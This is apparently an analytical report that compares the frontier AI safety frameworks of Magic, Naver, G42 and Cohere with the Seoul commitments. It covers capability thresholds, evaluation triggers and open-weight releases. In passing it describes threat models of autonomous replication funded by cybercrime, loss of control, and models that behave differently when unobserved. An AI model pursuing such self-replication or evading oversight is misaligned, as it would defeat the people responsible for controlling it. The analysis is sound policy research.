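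G42's framework was also largely a plan when it came out. Cabral reported in *Abu Dhabi's G42 launches AI safety framework amid global concern* that the company would spend the first six months establishing basic security protocols and complete the operational rollout within twelve months. G42 met the Paris deadline for publishing, but by its own schedule the framework might not be fully in operation until February 2026.

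## Which dangers and capability levels do Magic, Naver and G42 name?

Magic named four dangers and described the level of model capability at which each would need strong safeguards. G42 set thresholds for two dangers, biological weapons and cyberattacks. Naver named two broad kinds of risk, loss of control and misuse, but didn't state which model capabilities would make either intolerable.

Under Paragraph II of the Seoul text, signatories should set checkable thresholds for the dangers they list, with reasons and specific examples. Magic wrote its policy before signing the commitments, but METR and others count the policy as Magic's framework, so it seems fair to apply the same test.

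### Magic

Magic's policy covers cyberoffence (using AI for hacking), automated AI research, autonomous replication and, "potentially", help with biological weapons. METR reproduces all four definitions. The one for cyberoffence is the most detailed, which makes sense for a company whose product writes code. Magic was worried about a model that is "effective at real-world cyberoffense operations", and gave three illustrations:

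- With the model's help, a malicious expert can break critical infrastructure, or discover new zero-days (software flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about), for a tenth of the previous cost or less.
- The model makes it possible to get classified information out of a major government that was previously out of reach.
- A malicious person with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computing power has "a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure".

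The undergraduate example is almost a test plan. It specifies the attacker's skill, time, budget and target, and a company could stage a similar attack on a copy of a power company's network. But it doesn't define a "substantial" chance, which could reasonably mean 5 per cent or 50 per cent.

Magic didn't fix the baseline for its tenfold fall in cost, so the threshold is less exact than it looks. Suppose an expert without AI needs $500,000 to find a certain kind of flaw, and Magic's model cuts this to $40,000. Compared with the expert working without AI, the cost has fallen by a factor of 12.5, so the model crosses the threshold. But if a competitor's model has already cut the cost to $50,000, Magic's model improves on it by a factor of only 1.25. Magic could then argue that its model is well below the threshold, although it would be just as useful to a criminal. Google DeepMind used a similar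 figure in February 2025, a reduction in cost of "an order of magnitude or more", but it set the AI tools of 2024 as the baseline, so a competitor's later progress can't move its threshold.

For AI research, Magic described a model that brings about "a dramatic acceleration" in the growth of effective compute, or that could take over the work of senior machine learning researchers. It was concerned that such a model could help spread or strengthen other dangerous abilities. Magic didn't define "dramatic". Three months later, Anthropic used almost the same phrase and quantified it as two years of average progress in one year. OpenAI's 2025 framework also has a quantitative threshold, which Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) single out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* as one of the few in the industry. A model would reach this threshold if it delivered an improvement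 as large as the one from o1 to o3 in a fifth of the time such progress took in 2024, and sustained that pace for several months.

Magic's alternative condition is also harder to meet than Anthropic's, because it concerns replacing senior researchers rather than entry-level staff. A model that did all of a laboratory's junior research could meet Anthropic's threshold but not Magic's, unless it also sped up progress dramatically.

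Autonomous replication means that an AI system keeps itself running and makes copies of itself without human help. Magic describes a model that could support itself through cybercrime if given access to its own weights and told to do so, and could use the proceeds "to create arbitrarily many replicas of itself". This definition doesn't address whether the model would try without being told. It is also oddly narrow. Read literally, it excludes a model that pays for its servers with honest freelance work, which would be just as hard to shut down. Anthropic wrote more generally of systems "generating their own revenue". No company can test the whole sequence in Magic's definition without committing real crimes, so testers would have to check each step separately in simulation.

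A model reaches Magic's capability level for biological weapons if its expert-level guidance makes such weapons easier to develop or more severe. The policy's two examples are a model that enables a non-expert to synthesise "a viable pandemic agent" and one that enables an expert to synthesise a new biological threat.

Magic called all four levels "high-level" and "illustrative", which is the main weakness of its list. If a model did something slightly different from the examples, or only part of one, Magic could reasonably say it never meant them as exact limits. But Magic also wrote that these levels "would require strong mitigations", which is firmer than the "may" and "might" common in such documents.

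### Naver

Naver (2024) divided the dangers of AI into two categories, loss of control and misuse. It defined loss of control as AI systems "causing severe disempowerment of the human species", and misuse as using AI systems to develop "hazardous biochemical weapons" or in some other way "against their original purpose". Naver revised this framework in 2026.

The definition of loss of control describes a catastrophe, the disempowerment of humanity, without mentioning any ability that might lead to it. Nobody can usefully test for that outcome, though a tester can check whether a model can copy itself to another server or behaves differently when it seems to be unobserved. The definition of misuse is too broad. It covers both a student who persuades a shopping assistant to write an essay and a terrorist who asks it about nerve agents, because both are using the assistant against its original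 purpose.

Naver manages loss of control with what it calls a risk assessment scale. Its three steps, "hyper-scale", "frontier" and "future" AI, measure how advanced a system is rather than how dangerous it is. The steps determine how often Naver evaluates a system, and frontier systems are evaluated at least every three months. Naver also promised to "look for signs of alarm", but it didn't describe any or define a result that would count as failing an evaluation. For future AI, presumably the most dangerous class, it postponed setting a schedule until the capabilities of such systems become clearer.

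Naver uses a two-by-two matrix for misuse. The rows show the system's purpose, and the columns show how much the system needs safety guardrails.

| Purpose of the system | Low need for guardrails | High need for guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| General | Deploy it and monitor it afterwards | Withhold it until further safety measures are in place |
| Special | Open it only to authorised users | Do not deploy it |

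The matrix is easy to understand and connects a judgement about risk with a decision about release, but placing a model in it is difficult. To choose the column, Naver's teams work together to "identify and calculate the probability of risks" over the life of the system. Naver didn't say what probability separates low from high, or what harm the probability refers to, so two teams could both follow the framework and put the same model in different columns.

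The row is easier to choose, but it is a poor guide to danger. A general chatbot trained on most of the internet may be more helpful to someone planning a poisoning than a specialised tool for reading chest X-rays. Naver's only example of a special use is "biochemical weaponization", which is confusing because one of the two options for special-purpose systems is to give them to authorised users. Naver may have had in mind a system for legitimate chemistry or biology whose abilities would also help someone make a weapon. It presumably didn't mean that it would authorise people to use a system designed for making weapons.

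METR was right to leave Naver off its list of companies with capability thresholds, because a threshold has to be checkable and only Naver can know which cell a model belongs in. Naver could reasonably argue that the Seoul text allows thresholds based on how people will use a model, and that the cell marked "do not deploy" is one of these, but that wouldn't make the cell checkable.

### G42

G42 defined a capability threshold as a point at which a model "requires substantially enhanced safeguards", then gave what it called an initial list of two thresholds. METR quotes both definitions from the full framework.

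A model crosses G42's biological threshold by "enabling an individual with only introductory biology experience in developing a biological weapon". G42's examples of such help are detailed advice and the automation of biological processes. A model also crosses the threshold if it helps to design new biological weapons "with substantially greater potential for damage". The novice in the first criterion closely resembles the one in OpenAI's 2023 framework, which gave an introductory undergraduate biology course as an example of basic training.

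G42 also mentioned biological design tools, which are AI models that specialists use to design proteins and other biological material. It said there was less research on testing these tools or making them safe, but considered it critical to develop measures for them. Magic's biological level fits these tools badly because it is about "expert-level guidance", and a tool may design a dangerous molecule without guiding anyone.

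G42's threshold for hacking is much vaguer. It covers "automating powerful cyber offensive operations against unsecured or secured targets" if this could cause "critical damage". "Unsecured or secured" includes every target, so the definition depends entirely on "powerful" and "critical". G42 doesn't specify a budget, an attacker or a reduction in cost. A program that automatically scans for unpatched servers and locks their files might qualify if one of the servers belonged to a hospital, or G42 might decide that the attack was too simple to be powerful.

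G42 overstated the scope of its framework in a press release, where it claimed "clear capability thresholds" for biological threats, cybersecurity and "autonomous decision-making risks". The summary on G42's website lists autonomous operation, together with advanced manipulation, only under "potential future additions", and the initial list that METR quotes contains neither.

### Could an outsider tell that a model had crossed the line?

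An outside expert with full access to a model could partly test it against Magic's definitions by hiring a few talented undergraduates, giving them the three months and the computing budget, and reporting how far they got. For G42's biological threshold, the expert would know whom to recruit but would have to decide how much help counts as "enabling". G42's hacking threshold and Naver's matrix would give the expert almost nothing to measure.

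The companies did somewhat better on examples than on reasons. Magic's attackers and G42's biology novice are specific enough to count as the examples paragraph II asks for, while Naver offered only the phrase about biochemical weapons. But Magic's definitions include no reason for drawing the line at a tenfold reduction in cost rather than a threefold one, or at $1 million rather than $100,000. G42 explained more about why it left some dangers out. Stelling and colleagues scored only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 above 10 per cent for explaining their omissions. The researchers work at SaferAI, which helped G42 write its framework, and they disclose this connection.

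The larger companies have much the same problem. Eight of the twelve companies in the same study scored 10 per cent or less for quantitative thresholds, and none documented how it had decided how much risk to accept. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a comparison of AI companies by an American non-profit, still advised Google DeepMind to make its thresholds "measurable and risk-tiered". Google DeepMind hadn't solved the problem either, so Naver and G42 can't fairly be blamed for failing to solve it.

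Still, it was possible to publish numbers. According to METR, xAI's draft framework of February 2025 suggested thresholds for scores on public and private tests, such as 15 per cent on a virology test on which expert virologists average 22.1 per cent. Such a score is only a rough indication of whether someone could make a weapon, but anyone with access to the test and the model can check it. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's figures for hacking, and the final framework that xAI published the next month no longer contained the specific thresholds. Outsiders could see both changes because the draft had given numbers, whereas Naver could have become more tolerant of risk without any change to its matrix.

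### A novice and a pathogen protocol

To see the differences, suppose a company finishes a general-purpose chatbot in February 2025 and recruits forty people who have each taken one university biology course. It asks them to carry out, on a harmless microbe, a laboratory protocol that is also needed to produce a dangerous pathogen. Twenty of them may use only what was online in 2023, and two succeed. The other twenty can also use a version of the chatbot without its usual safety training, and nine succeed. The protocol is one of several difficult steps in making a weapon, and the company hasn't tested the others.

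This was a realistic worry at the time. That same month, OpenAI reported that its deep research system, before safeguards, was "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats". METR quotes this passage.

Anthropic's 2024 policy requires the company to show that the model is safely below the weapons threshold, and a jump from two successes to nine makes that hard. The trial doesn't prove that the model has reached the threshold, since the novices might fail at the next step. Anthropic would need either to test the remaining steps and find that novices still fail at them, or to apply its stronger safeguards.

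A chatbot that more than quadruples the success rate on a relevant protocol seems to meet the first sentence of Magic's definition, which covers expert-level guidance that makes biological weapons more accessible. But the next sentence describes a non-expert who can synthesise a viable pandemic agent, and completing one step falls well short of that. The pathogen also matters. Anthrax can kill many people but doesn't normally spread from person to person, so a model that took a novice all the way to an anthrax weapon might still not meet the pandemic example. Magic would have to decide which sentence counts, assuming its duty to run such tests had begun at all.

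G42's threshold describes the people in the trial almost exactly, and it covers anthrax as well as a pandemic virus. It is unclear whether "enabling" someone "in developing" a weapon means helping with the work or making it possible to finish. If it means helping, the chatbot has crossed the threshold. G42's shorter definition supports this reading. It covers capabilities that "could facilitate biological security threats", and helping a novice through a difficult step facilitates one, so G42 would have a weak case for treating the model as harmless.

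At Naver, the chatbot would go in the row for general-purpose systems, and its treatment would depend on the column. A cautious team would surely choose "high", because Naver names biochemical weapons as a danger, and would withhold the model until it had better safeguards. Another team might argue that one step isn't a weapon, choose "low", and release the model with monitoring. The framework would not show that the second team was wrong. Naver might also never have run the trial, because its three-monthly evaluations are for loss of control and it set no comparable schedule for misuse. The three datasets it named for evaluating its own models specialise in Korean culture and society, so they would do little to measure help with a pathogen.

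None of these companies could have settled the case by measurement alone. OpenAI concedes in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that its own assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would get from a model's help to a weapon. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, described an emerging consensus on a core threshold for biology in its May 2025 brief *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, but acknowledged that setting and evaluating such thresholds can be challenging. This uncertainty is a good excuse for imprecise wording, but it also makes a rule for unclear results more important. In this example, Anthropic's rule matters more than its definition of the threshold, which is about as vague as G42's.

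### Dangers named and omitted

METR found that the policies most often cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Magic described a capability level for all three, G42 for biological weapons and cyberattacks, and Naver for none.

Leaving out a danger can be reasonable. Anthropic had no threshold for hacking at the time of the Paris summit, and G42 had little reason to worry about automated AI research while other companies had much better models for it, because a model that trails the frontier is unlikely to speed up progress there. The same argument doesn't work for weapons, because a model can help a novice make one even if a competitor's model would help more.

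Magic's and G42's omission of chemical weapons is therefore harder to defend. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template meant for developers in their position, treats chemical and biological weapons as a single danger, and METR was one of G42's advisers. It is also odd that Naver's framework doesn't name cyberattacks as a danger. In April 2024, two months before publishing it, Naver held a public red-teaming event in which participants tried to provoke harmful answers from language models. Naver lists cyberattacks among the event's seven themes.

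| Danger | Magic | Naver (2024) | G42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Illustrative level | Named, no level | Threshold |
| Chemical weapons | Omitted | Named (as "biochemical"), no level | Omitted |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted |
| Cyberattacks | Illustrative level | Omitted | Threshold |
| Automated AI research | Illustrative level | Omitted | Omitted |
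| Autonomous replication or operation | Illustrative level | Covered only by the general category of loss of control | Possible addition |
| Loss of control in general | Omitted | Named, no level | Omitted |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Omitted | Omitted | Possible addition |

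## Does Cohere's framework set a limit on severe risk?

Cohere's framework does not set the kind of limit that the Seoul text describes. Its condition for releasing a model compares each new model with its predecessors, so a model could pass while being far more dangerous than anything Cohere had released before. Cohere deliberately left out capability thresholds. It thinks a framework should deal mainly with the harms its customers are likely to face, and some of its reasons are good.

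### The argument from enterprise use

Magic and G42 started from dangerous things a model might be able to do, while Cohere started from who would be using it. In its view, the harm a model causes depends on the people who have access to it, the product built around it and the data connected to it. A model that summarises contracts for a bank's lawyers, for example, has different users from a public chatbot. Cohere sells to businesses and public bodies, which use its models for jobs such as customer support and searching financial records. It therefore prioritises the risks that matter most to those customers, and rates each harm by how likely and how severe it would be in their workplaces.

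The premise about context, which also appears in the Seoul text, is hard to dispute, but it doesn't by itself justify leaving out catastrophes, since a business customer could suffer or cause one. Cohere bases that omission on a separate judgement about evidence, that a company should concentrate on risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today".

Much of the document is therefore about ordinary information security, such as access controls and penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break into a system. It also covers settings that let customers choose how cautious a model is. The "strict" setting blocks profanity, explicit content and violence, while the "contextual" setting allows a teacher or journalist to generate text about violent historical events. Cohere also treats refusing too often as a possible harm, for example if a model declines to summarise non-English résumés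 more often than English ones.

### Four harms and their ratings

Cohere illustrates its method with four examples.

| Harm | Example | Cause | Likelihood | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory outcome | Summarising résumés for managers who are hiring | Unintentional | High | High |
| Insecure code | Writing code for developers who manage company data | Unintentional | Medium to high | Medium to high |
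| Child sexual exploitation and abuse | Asking a writing assistant for stories that contain child sexual abuse material | Malicious | Low | Very high |
| Malware | Asking for code that could help to spread malware | Malicious | Low | High to very high |

Cohere rates both malicious harms "low" because it expects its customers to control how their staff use company systems. It acknowledges that the same models would have a different risk profile in a consumer chatbot.

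Cohere gives no rule for combining the two ratings, so the table doesn't show whether malware should get more or less attention than biased hiring summaries. Elsewhere in the framework, Cohere says it focuses on risks with "a high likelihood of occurring", which gives rare disasters lower priority. Suppose one fault has a 1 in 2 chance of happening in a given year and would cost $200,000, while another has a 1 in 1,000 chance and would cost $1 billion. A company that concentrated on likely harms would work on the first, even though its expected cost is $100,000 a year and the second's is $1 million.

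### Why Cohere doubts the catastrophic risks

Cohere discusses the dangers that dominate other companies' frameworks in two paragraphs in the second half of the document. The passage presents capability thresholds as "one approach" in the industry and mentions biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, autonomy, self-replication and autonomous research, but not chemical weapons. Cohere doesn't rate any of these dangers or promise to test for them. In its own list of risks, the closest item to loss of control is "excessive agency", a security term for software that has more freedom to act than its task requires.

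Cohere's objection is that research on these dangers is immature. Its evidence is a paper on biological risk, several of whose authors worked at Cohere, including the co-founder Nick Frosst. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, reviewed four attempts to measure whether language models help people plan a biological attack:

- Three small groups of students with no scientific training used chatbots to plan an attack. The researchers concluded that such models would make pandemic agents widely accessible, but they had no comparison group using only the internet.
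- RAND randomly assigned 45 participants to work with the internet alone or with the internet and a language model. The plans made with a model did not score significantly higher.
- OpenAI ran a larger trial with 50 biology PhDs and 50 undergraduates, and also found no statistically significant benefit.
- Anthropic reported a "minor uplift" from Claude 3, without full details of its method.

Peppin and colleagues also pointed out that information is only an early step towards an attack. Someone would still have to obtain materials, produce the pathogen, test it and spread it. They cited estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access to materials. They recommended studying the whole chain of steps and paying more attention to specialised biological models than to general-purpose models, which are Cohere's main product.

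This was a reasonable argument against confident claims that 2024 models had made biological attacks much easier. Cohere also had reason to be sceptical of other companies' thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that these often depend on words such as "severe" and "acceptable".

But Cohere's summary of the research is not quite accurate. Cohere says existing work "does not systematically compare" language models with the internet, although three of the four studies in its own source made that comparison. A fairer summary would have been that the comparisons found little difference. Even that would be weak reassurance, because a trial with a few dozen people can easily miss a real effect. The evidence was also quickly becoming outdated. OpenAI published its warning about its deep research system in the same month that Cohere published its framework.

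Doubt about whether a danger exists is not a good reason to have no threshold for it, because a threshold is a conditional promise. A company can believe its models are nowhere near helping anyone make a weapon and still say what it would do if a test showed otherwise. If Cohere is right, keeping the promise will require little beyond occasional testing. Peppin and colleagues themselves wrote that dismissing the possibility of AI-assisted biological harm "would be irresponsible", and that it was essential to keep assessing new generations of models. Cohere used their criticisms in its framework but did not commit to the assessments.

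### No worse than the last model

Cohere does have a release condition, which it calls its "bright line". Cohere considers a model safe to launch when tests show "no significant regressions" from the versions it has already launched. Its modelling team evaluates the new model's performance and safety shortly before launch. If the model does worse than before on any test, the company investigates and fixes the problem. Cohere's chief scientist makes the final decision.

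This constraint would require Cohere to correct a new model before release if it produced more biased text or was easier to attack, even if it was better at everything customers pay for. One of the tests is BOLD, a public benchmark for bias in generated text. Cohere promises to publish such results, so outsiders can check part of the work.

However, the condition doesn't limit how much harm a model can do. For example, testers might send 200 requests for malware to an old model and a new one, and find that each complies with ten. None of the old model's ten programs work, but eight of the new model's do. The refusal rate is still 95 per cent, so there is no regression in safety. The new model's greater skill at programming would even count as an improvement in performance.

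Cohere's models have improved in roughly this way. *Introducing Command A+* (2026) reports that Cohere's newest large model scored 25 per cent on Terminal-Bench Hard, a test of coding tasks that a model carries out by itself, up from 3 per cent for an earlier model, Command A Reasoning. A jump like this should prompt new tests for hacking ability, even though it doesn't show that Command A+ is dangerous. A rule that applies only when things get worse would not require those tests.

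Cohere also doesn't define "significant". If it treated a one-percentage-point fall in the refusal rate as insignificant, the rate could fall by ten points over ten releases, unless Cohere compared each model with all earlier versions and not just the latest.

### Measured against the Seoul text

The framework includes few of the things that paragraphs II and IV ask for.

| What the Seoul text asks for | What Cohere provides |
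|---|---|
| **Paragraph II** | |
| Thresholds at which severe risk becomes intolerable | None |
| Checks on whether a model has reached a threshold or is getting close | Comparison with earlier models, which gives no fixed level to approach |
| Advice on thresholds from trusted actors, including the home government where appropriate | Feedback on the framework from researchers at two non-profits, but no thresholds for them to advise on |
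| Consistency with relevant international agreements | Not discussed |
| An explanation of how the company chose its thresholds | An explanation of why it prefers another approach |
| Specific examples of intolerable situations | Four examples of harm, none of which it calls intolerable |
| **Paragraph IV** | |
| A process for models that reach a threshold | A process for fixing regressions before release |
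| Further development and deployment only if the remaining risk stays below the threshold | A condition for release, but none for development |
| No development or deployment at all if mitigations cannot reduce the risk enough | No such commitment |

METR doesn't list Cohere among the companies with conditions for halting deployment or among those with conditions for halting development. Cohere does promise not to launch a model with significant regressions, but METR was looking for a commitment to stop if dangerous capabilities emerge before the safeguards are ready, and Cohere's condition doesn't mention dangerous capabilities.

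Cohere could have met paragraph II without giving up its own view of risk, because the Seoul text allows thresholds based on how people will use a model. For example, it could have limited a model able to write working malware to customers who control and log its use, and withheld it from the general public. Instead, it wrote that what counts as an "acceptable" model must adapt to each customer. That may make sense for a bank that wants extra tests, but it leaves no minimum standard for severe risk that applies to everyone.

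Cohere might also argue that these paragraphs don't bind it because they cover only frontier models. That argument would be awkward, because Cohere named its document the *Secure AI Frontier Model Framework* and presented it as part of its Seoul commitments.

### When anyone can download the model

The enterprise argument is strongest when a customer runs Cohere's model on its own servers. A bank, for example, might let only its employees use the model. They would log in under their own names, and the bank could keep records and dismiss anyone who misused the system. A criminal would have to get a job there or break in, so Cohere's "low" rating for malicious use seems sensible.

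Cohere has no access to customers' data in fully private deployments and leaves the monitoring to them, so it is estimating the effect of controls it cannot observe. A business setting may also make some misuse easier, because Cohere's customers include healthcare organisations, some of which might employ people with the laboratory skills and equipment that an attacker would otherwise find hard to get.

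The argument fails once Cohere publishes a model's weights. It released Command A+ on 20 May 2026. According to the documentation, customers who use the model through Cohere's own deployment options must follow their contracts and the company's usage policy, but anyone else can download it under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows people to use, alter and redistribute it, including commercially. The model can run on two rented Nvidia H100 chips. One compressed version, Cohere Labs' *command-a-plus-05-2026-w4a4*, had 86,408 downloads in a single month. Some were probably repeat or automated downloads, but Cohere can't know who all the users are. The accompanying model card includes no results from safety tests.

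Cohere had released weights before, but VentureBeat reports that this was its first use of the Apache licence. The earlier open models had a non-commercial licence, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology website. That licence does little to support the enterprise argument, because it limited the downloads to non-commercial use. It would not have deterred anyone planning a crime either, so for misuse the important change comes when the weights become available, whatever the licence.

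Cohere's *Usage Policy* lets it restrict, suspend or end the access of someone who misuses its services, but Cohere can't do this to someone who runs a copy of the model on their own computer. It also can't make that person install a security fix.

The two "low" ratings in Cohere's table have no basis for a downloaded model, because they depend on an employer's controls and someone who downloads the weights may not be working for an employer. Cohere said it would need to rate the harms again for a consumer chatbot, and by the same method it should have done so for downloaded models. The framework contains no such assessment and no separate condition for releasing weights. The malware rating matters most because Cohere's open-source releases include *North Mini Code*, which is built specifically for writing software.

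Cohere has serious reasons for publishing weights. According to BetaKit's *Cohere releases its most powerful AI model as open source*, Frosst argued that AI will empower people only if they own it, and the company wants to offer businesses an alternative to the Chinese models that dominate open-source AI. Publishing the weights may also add little danger. The Decoder's *Cohere open-sources its strongest model yet* puts Command A+ roughly level with Claude 4.5 Haiku, Mistral Medium 3.5 and Gemma 4 31B, one of Google's open-weight models, on a general index of ability, so someone who couldn't get Command A+ could probably find similar help elsewhere. This defends the release better than the enterprise argument does, but Cohere did not make it in its framework, and it would have to check that the argument still held for each stronger model whose weights it published.

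## How close to the frontier must a model be before the duties begin?

Magic, Naver and G42 all postponed some safety tests until a model was advanced enough to need them, but each judged this differently. Magic used a score on a coding test, Naver sorted AI systems into classes, and G42 compared its models with other companies' models that had already been tested. These rules are proximity triggers, which none of the three leading developers had when the Paris summit opened. A good trigger saves a small company a lot of work at little risk, but with a bad one the postponed tests may never be required.

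### Why a weaker model may need fewer tests

The main argument for a trigger is cost. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes three ways to test for dangerous capabilities, which differ greatly in the effort they take:

- A relative capability assessment compares a new model's benchmark scores with those of a model that someone has already evaluated. Most of the work is automatic, so it takes only days.
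- A bottleneck assessment checks for a skill that attackers usually lack, such as fixing a failed laboratory experiment. It takes between a few days and a couple of weeks, or longer if the results are unclear.
- A threat simulation assessment reproduces much of an attack with harmless substitutes. For example, novices might attempt a laboratory procedure with and without the model's help. The Forum calls such studies "extremely resource intensive" and doubts that they are feasible for every model.

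According to the Forum, a developer can usually assess a model below the frontier by comparing it with a stronger model that has already been tested. If last year's best model couldn't help a novice make a weapon, a model that does worse on every relevant test probably can't either, so the company would learn very little from a trial with dozens of volunteers. Developers typically skip these assessments altogether for a model they expect to stay well below the frontier on broad tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

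This reasoning depends on why the older model was safe. It may have lacked the dangerous ability, or it may have had it while its developer blocked harmful requests. In the second case, a slightly weaker model without the same safeguards could be more dangerous than the older one. The Forum therefore allows a comparison with a safeguarded model only if the new model will have similar safeguards.

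Broad tests can also miss an unusual skill. Some developers exempt models trained with less than a certain amount of compute, but the Forum notes an exception for specialised models, such as those trained mainly on biological sequences. It also says a new kind of ability that could help with laboratory work may justify thorough testing, even if the model's general scores are below the frontier.

### METR's template, step by step

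METR turned this reasoning into a procedure in its template for developers behind the frontier. METR describes its example drafts as illustrative and not as recommendations, and it left the scores in this one blank for each company to fill in. The template works as follows:

1. The company sets maximum scores on cheap tests of general knowledge, mathematics and programming, all below the best results of early 2024. Its models must stay under every one of them. METR calls this the general capability threshold.
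2. The company also sets maximum scores on cheap tests related to weapons, hacking and AI research. These are the pre-hazard thresholds, and they should be well below the scores of human experts and leading models.
3. The company confirms that it has not specially trained its models on chemical or biological data.
4. It works out how scores rise with training compute and forecasts when its models will reach the limits. Every three to six months, it discusses the scores and forecasts with an outside auditor.
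5. If a model reaches any of the maximum scores, or has had special training on chemical or biological data, the full measures take effect immediately.

The full measures begin with a thorough evaluation of that model. The evaluators look for tasks that any model with the dangerous ability should be able to do, then try to show that this model can't do them, even with the kind of effort that someone who had its weights might make. They repeat the evaluation for any model with four times the effective compute of the last one they evaluated, and at least every six months.

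METR supplied reference scores to help companies choose the pre-hazard thresholds.

| Danger | Cheap test | Human experts | Leading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | ProtocolQA (multiple-choice questions about laboratory protocols) | 79% | o1-preview 73.1%; GPT-4o 57.4% |
| Weapons | BioLP-Bench (biological laboratory protocols) | 38.4% | o1 33%; GPT-4o 20% |
| Hacking | eyeballvul (finding security flaws in software) | – | Claude 3 Opus 14.1%; Claude 3.5 Sonnet 13.1% |
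| Automated AI research | LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | – | Claude 3.5 Sonnet 48.8% |

Suppose a company sets its limit on BioLP-Bench at 15 per cent, which is less than half the average expert's score. A model that scores 16 per cent then needs the full evaluation, even if it is poor at mathematics and programming. The template's main strength is that a company can't use mediocre results elsewhere to excuse a worrying score in biology. The drawback is false alarms, since a model that scores 16 per cent is probably harmless. METR accepted this and wrote that it set the scores "conservatively to err on the side of safety".

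### Magic's 50 per cent

LiveCodeBench is a collection of competitive programming problems. A model solves one by writing a program that produces the expected output on the problem's test cases, as Stanford AIMS Lab's *LiveCodeBench* explains. According to the policy text that METR quotes, Magic's threshold is met when a model has finished a training run and solves more than 50 per cent of these problems. Magic must then add "a full system of dangerous capabilities evaluations and planned mitigations" to its policy before substantial further development and before releasing the model to the public.

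Strictly speaking, passing 50 per cent obliges Magic only to put the evaluations in its policy, not to run them. If it has no adequate evaluations when a model passes that score, Magic has promised to halt further development until they are ready. It has also promised that before it publicly releases a model that exceeds "the current frontier of coding performance", it will evaluate the model for dangerous capabilities and make sure its protective measures are sufficient.

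This leaves some doubt about whether Magic must test a model that scores 60 per cent while a competitor's scores 80. Magic must have its evaluations ready, but it explicitly promises to run them before release only if the model is better at coding than all others. Magic presumably meant to run them in other cases too, since it was willing to halt work to prepare them. But the policy would be clearer if the score alone triggered the tests, as it does in METR's template.

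### The choice of problems can decide the result

The score also depends on which problems the testers use, because a model that remembers a published solution gets a higher score without being a better programmer. LiveCodeBench keeps adding new problems from programming competitions, according to Artificial Analysis' *LiveCodeBench Benchmark Leaderboard*. Each problem carries its publication date, as Codesota's *LiveCodeBench* notes, so testers can leave out those a model may have seen during training.

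METR's reference score for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 48.8 per cent, comes from problems dated 1 April to 1 June 2024. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that there were 125 of them and that a Magic model did equally well:

- On these problems alone, the model solves 61 of 125, or 48.8 per cent, so the trigger doesn't go off.
- The testers then add 125 older problems, some of which were in the model's training data, and the model solves 75 of them. Its total is 136 of 250, or 54.4 per cent, and the trigger goes off.

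The model is the same in both cases, but in one Magic may carry on as before, and in the other it must have its evaluations ready or stop development. Even without the older problems, two more correct answers would have raised the score to 50.4 per cent.

Recent problems measure a model's real ability better, so a company could postpone its duties while following good testing practice. Magic's trigger gives no range of dates for the problems, though the sentence begins "Based on these scores", so Magic may have had a particular range in mind. METR recorded the dates for its reference score and noted that the model had one attempt at each problem. A trigger needs both details, because a model allowed ten attempts at each problem, with its best answer counted, will solve more of them.

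### Naver's three classes and its sixfold rule

Naver's framework has no starting score. Naver (2024) scheduled its evaluations for loss of control by class:

| Class | Naver's description | Evaluation schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscale AI | "Hyper-scale AI systems" | "Non-existent" |
| Frontier AI | Systems with the highest capabilities that exist now or will in the next few years | Every three months, or when performance rises sixfold |
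| Future AI | Systems that don't exist yet | To be decided later |

Naver writes above its chart that language models in general should be reviewed periodically, which is hard to reconcile with "non-existent". A hyperscale system is still subject to at least one check, because Naver's misuse matrix applies to systems of any class.

Naver uses training compute as a proxy for performance. If compute grows fivefold a year, a sixfold rise takes ln 6 / ln 5 ≈ 1.11 years, or about 13 months. By then, Naver would have done four quarterly evaluations. With steady growth, the sixfold rule would trigger an evaluation before the quarterly one only if compute grew by more than 6⁴, or about 1,300-fold, a year.

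The sixfold rule is useful because a company's computing power rises in jumps. If Naver finished a model with ten times the computing power of its predecessor three weeks after a quarterly evaluation, it would have to test the new model immediately instead of about ten weeks later.

The same calculation works for the leading developers' rules. In the table, fivefold growth represents computing power alone. Twelvefold growth is roughly the product of Anthropic's estimates for computing power and better algorithms (4.2 × 2.8).

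| Rise that prompts new tests | Developer | Time at fivefold growth a year | Time at twelvefold growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | OpenAI (beta) | 5 months | 3 months |
| Fourfold | Anthropic (version 2.0) | 10 months | 7 months |
| Sixfold | Naver; Google DeepMind (first version) | 13 months | 9 months |

Anthropic also tested models after six months of further improvements, so Naver's three-month limit was stricter on paper. But Anthropic had already found three months too short for good tests, and Naver never described what its quarterly evaluation involved.

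Microsoft, though one of the world's largest companies, was closer to the smaller signatories in this respect. In a passage that METR quotes, it promised a less intensive check of leading indicators at least every six months, with a deeper assessment only for models that demonstrate frontier capabilities.

### Was HyperCLOVA X a frontier model?

Naver's quarterly schedule matters only if Naver has a model in the frontier class. Nine weeks after publishing the framework, Naver (2024) described HyperCLOVA X, its main language model that year, as both "a frontier AI model" and the world's third "hyper-scale" generative model in a single sentence of *NAVER's approach to AI safety*. The framework treated these as separate classes, and HyperCLOVA X would have needed six rounds of evaluation between June 2024 and the end of 2025 as a frontier model but none as a hyperscale model.

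Read literally, the framework probably puts HyperCLOVA X in the hyperscale class. The frontier class is for systems with the highest capabilities, and Naver's post gives no scores to show that HyperCLOVA X matched the best models of the time. The post also describes frontier models only as "general-purpose, large-language models", which would include almost every chatbot's model, so Naver may have used "frontier" loosely, without meaning to classify anything.

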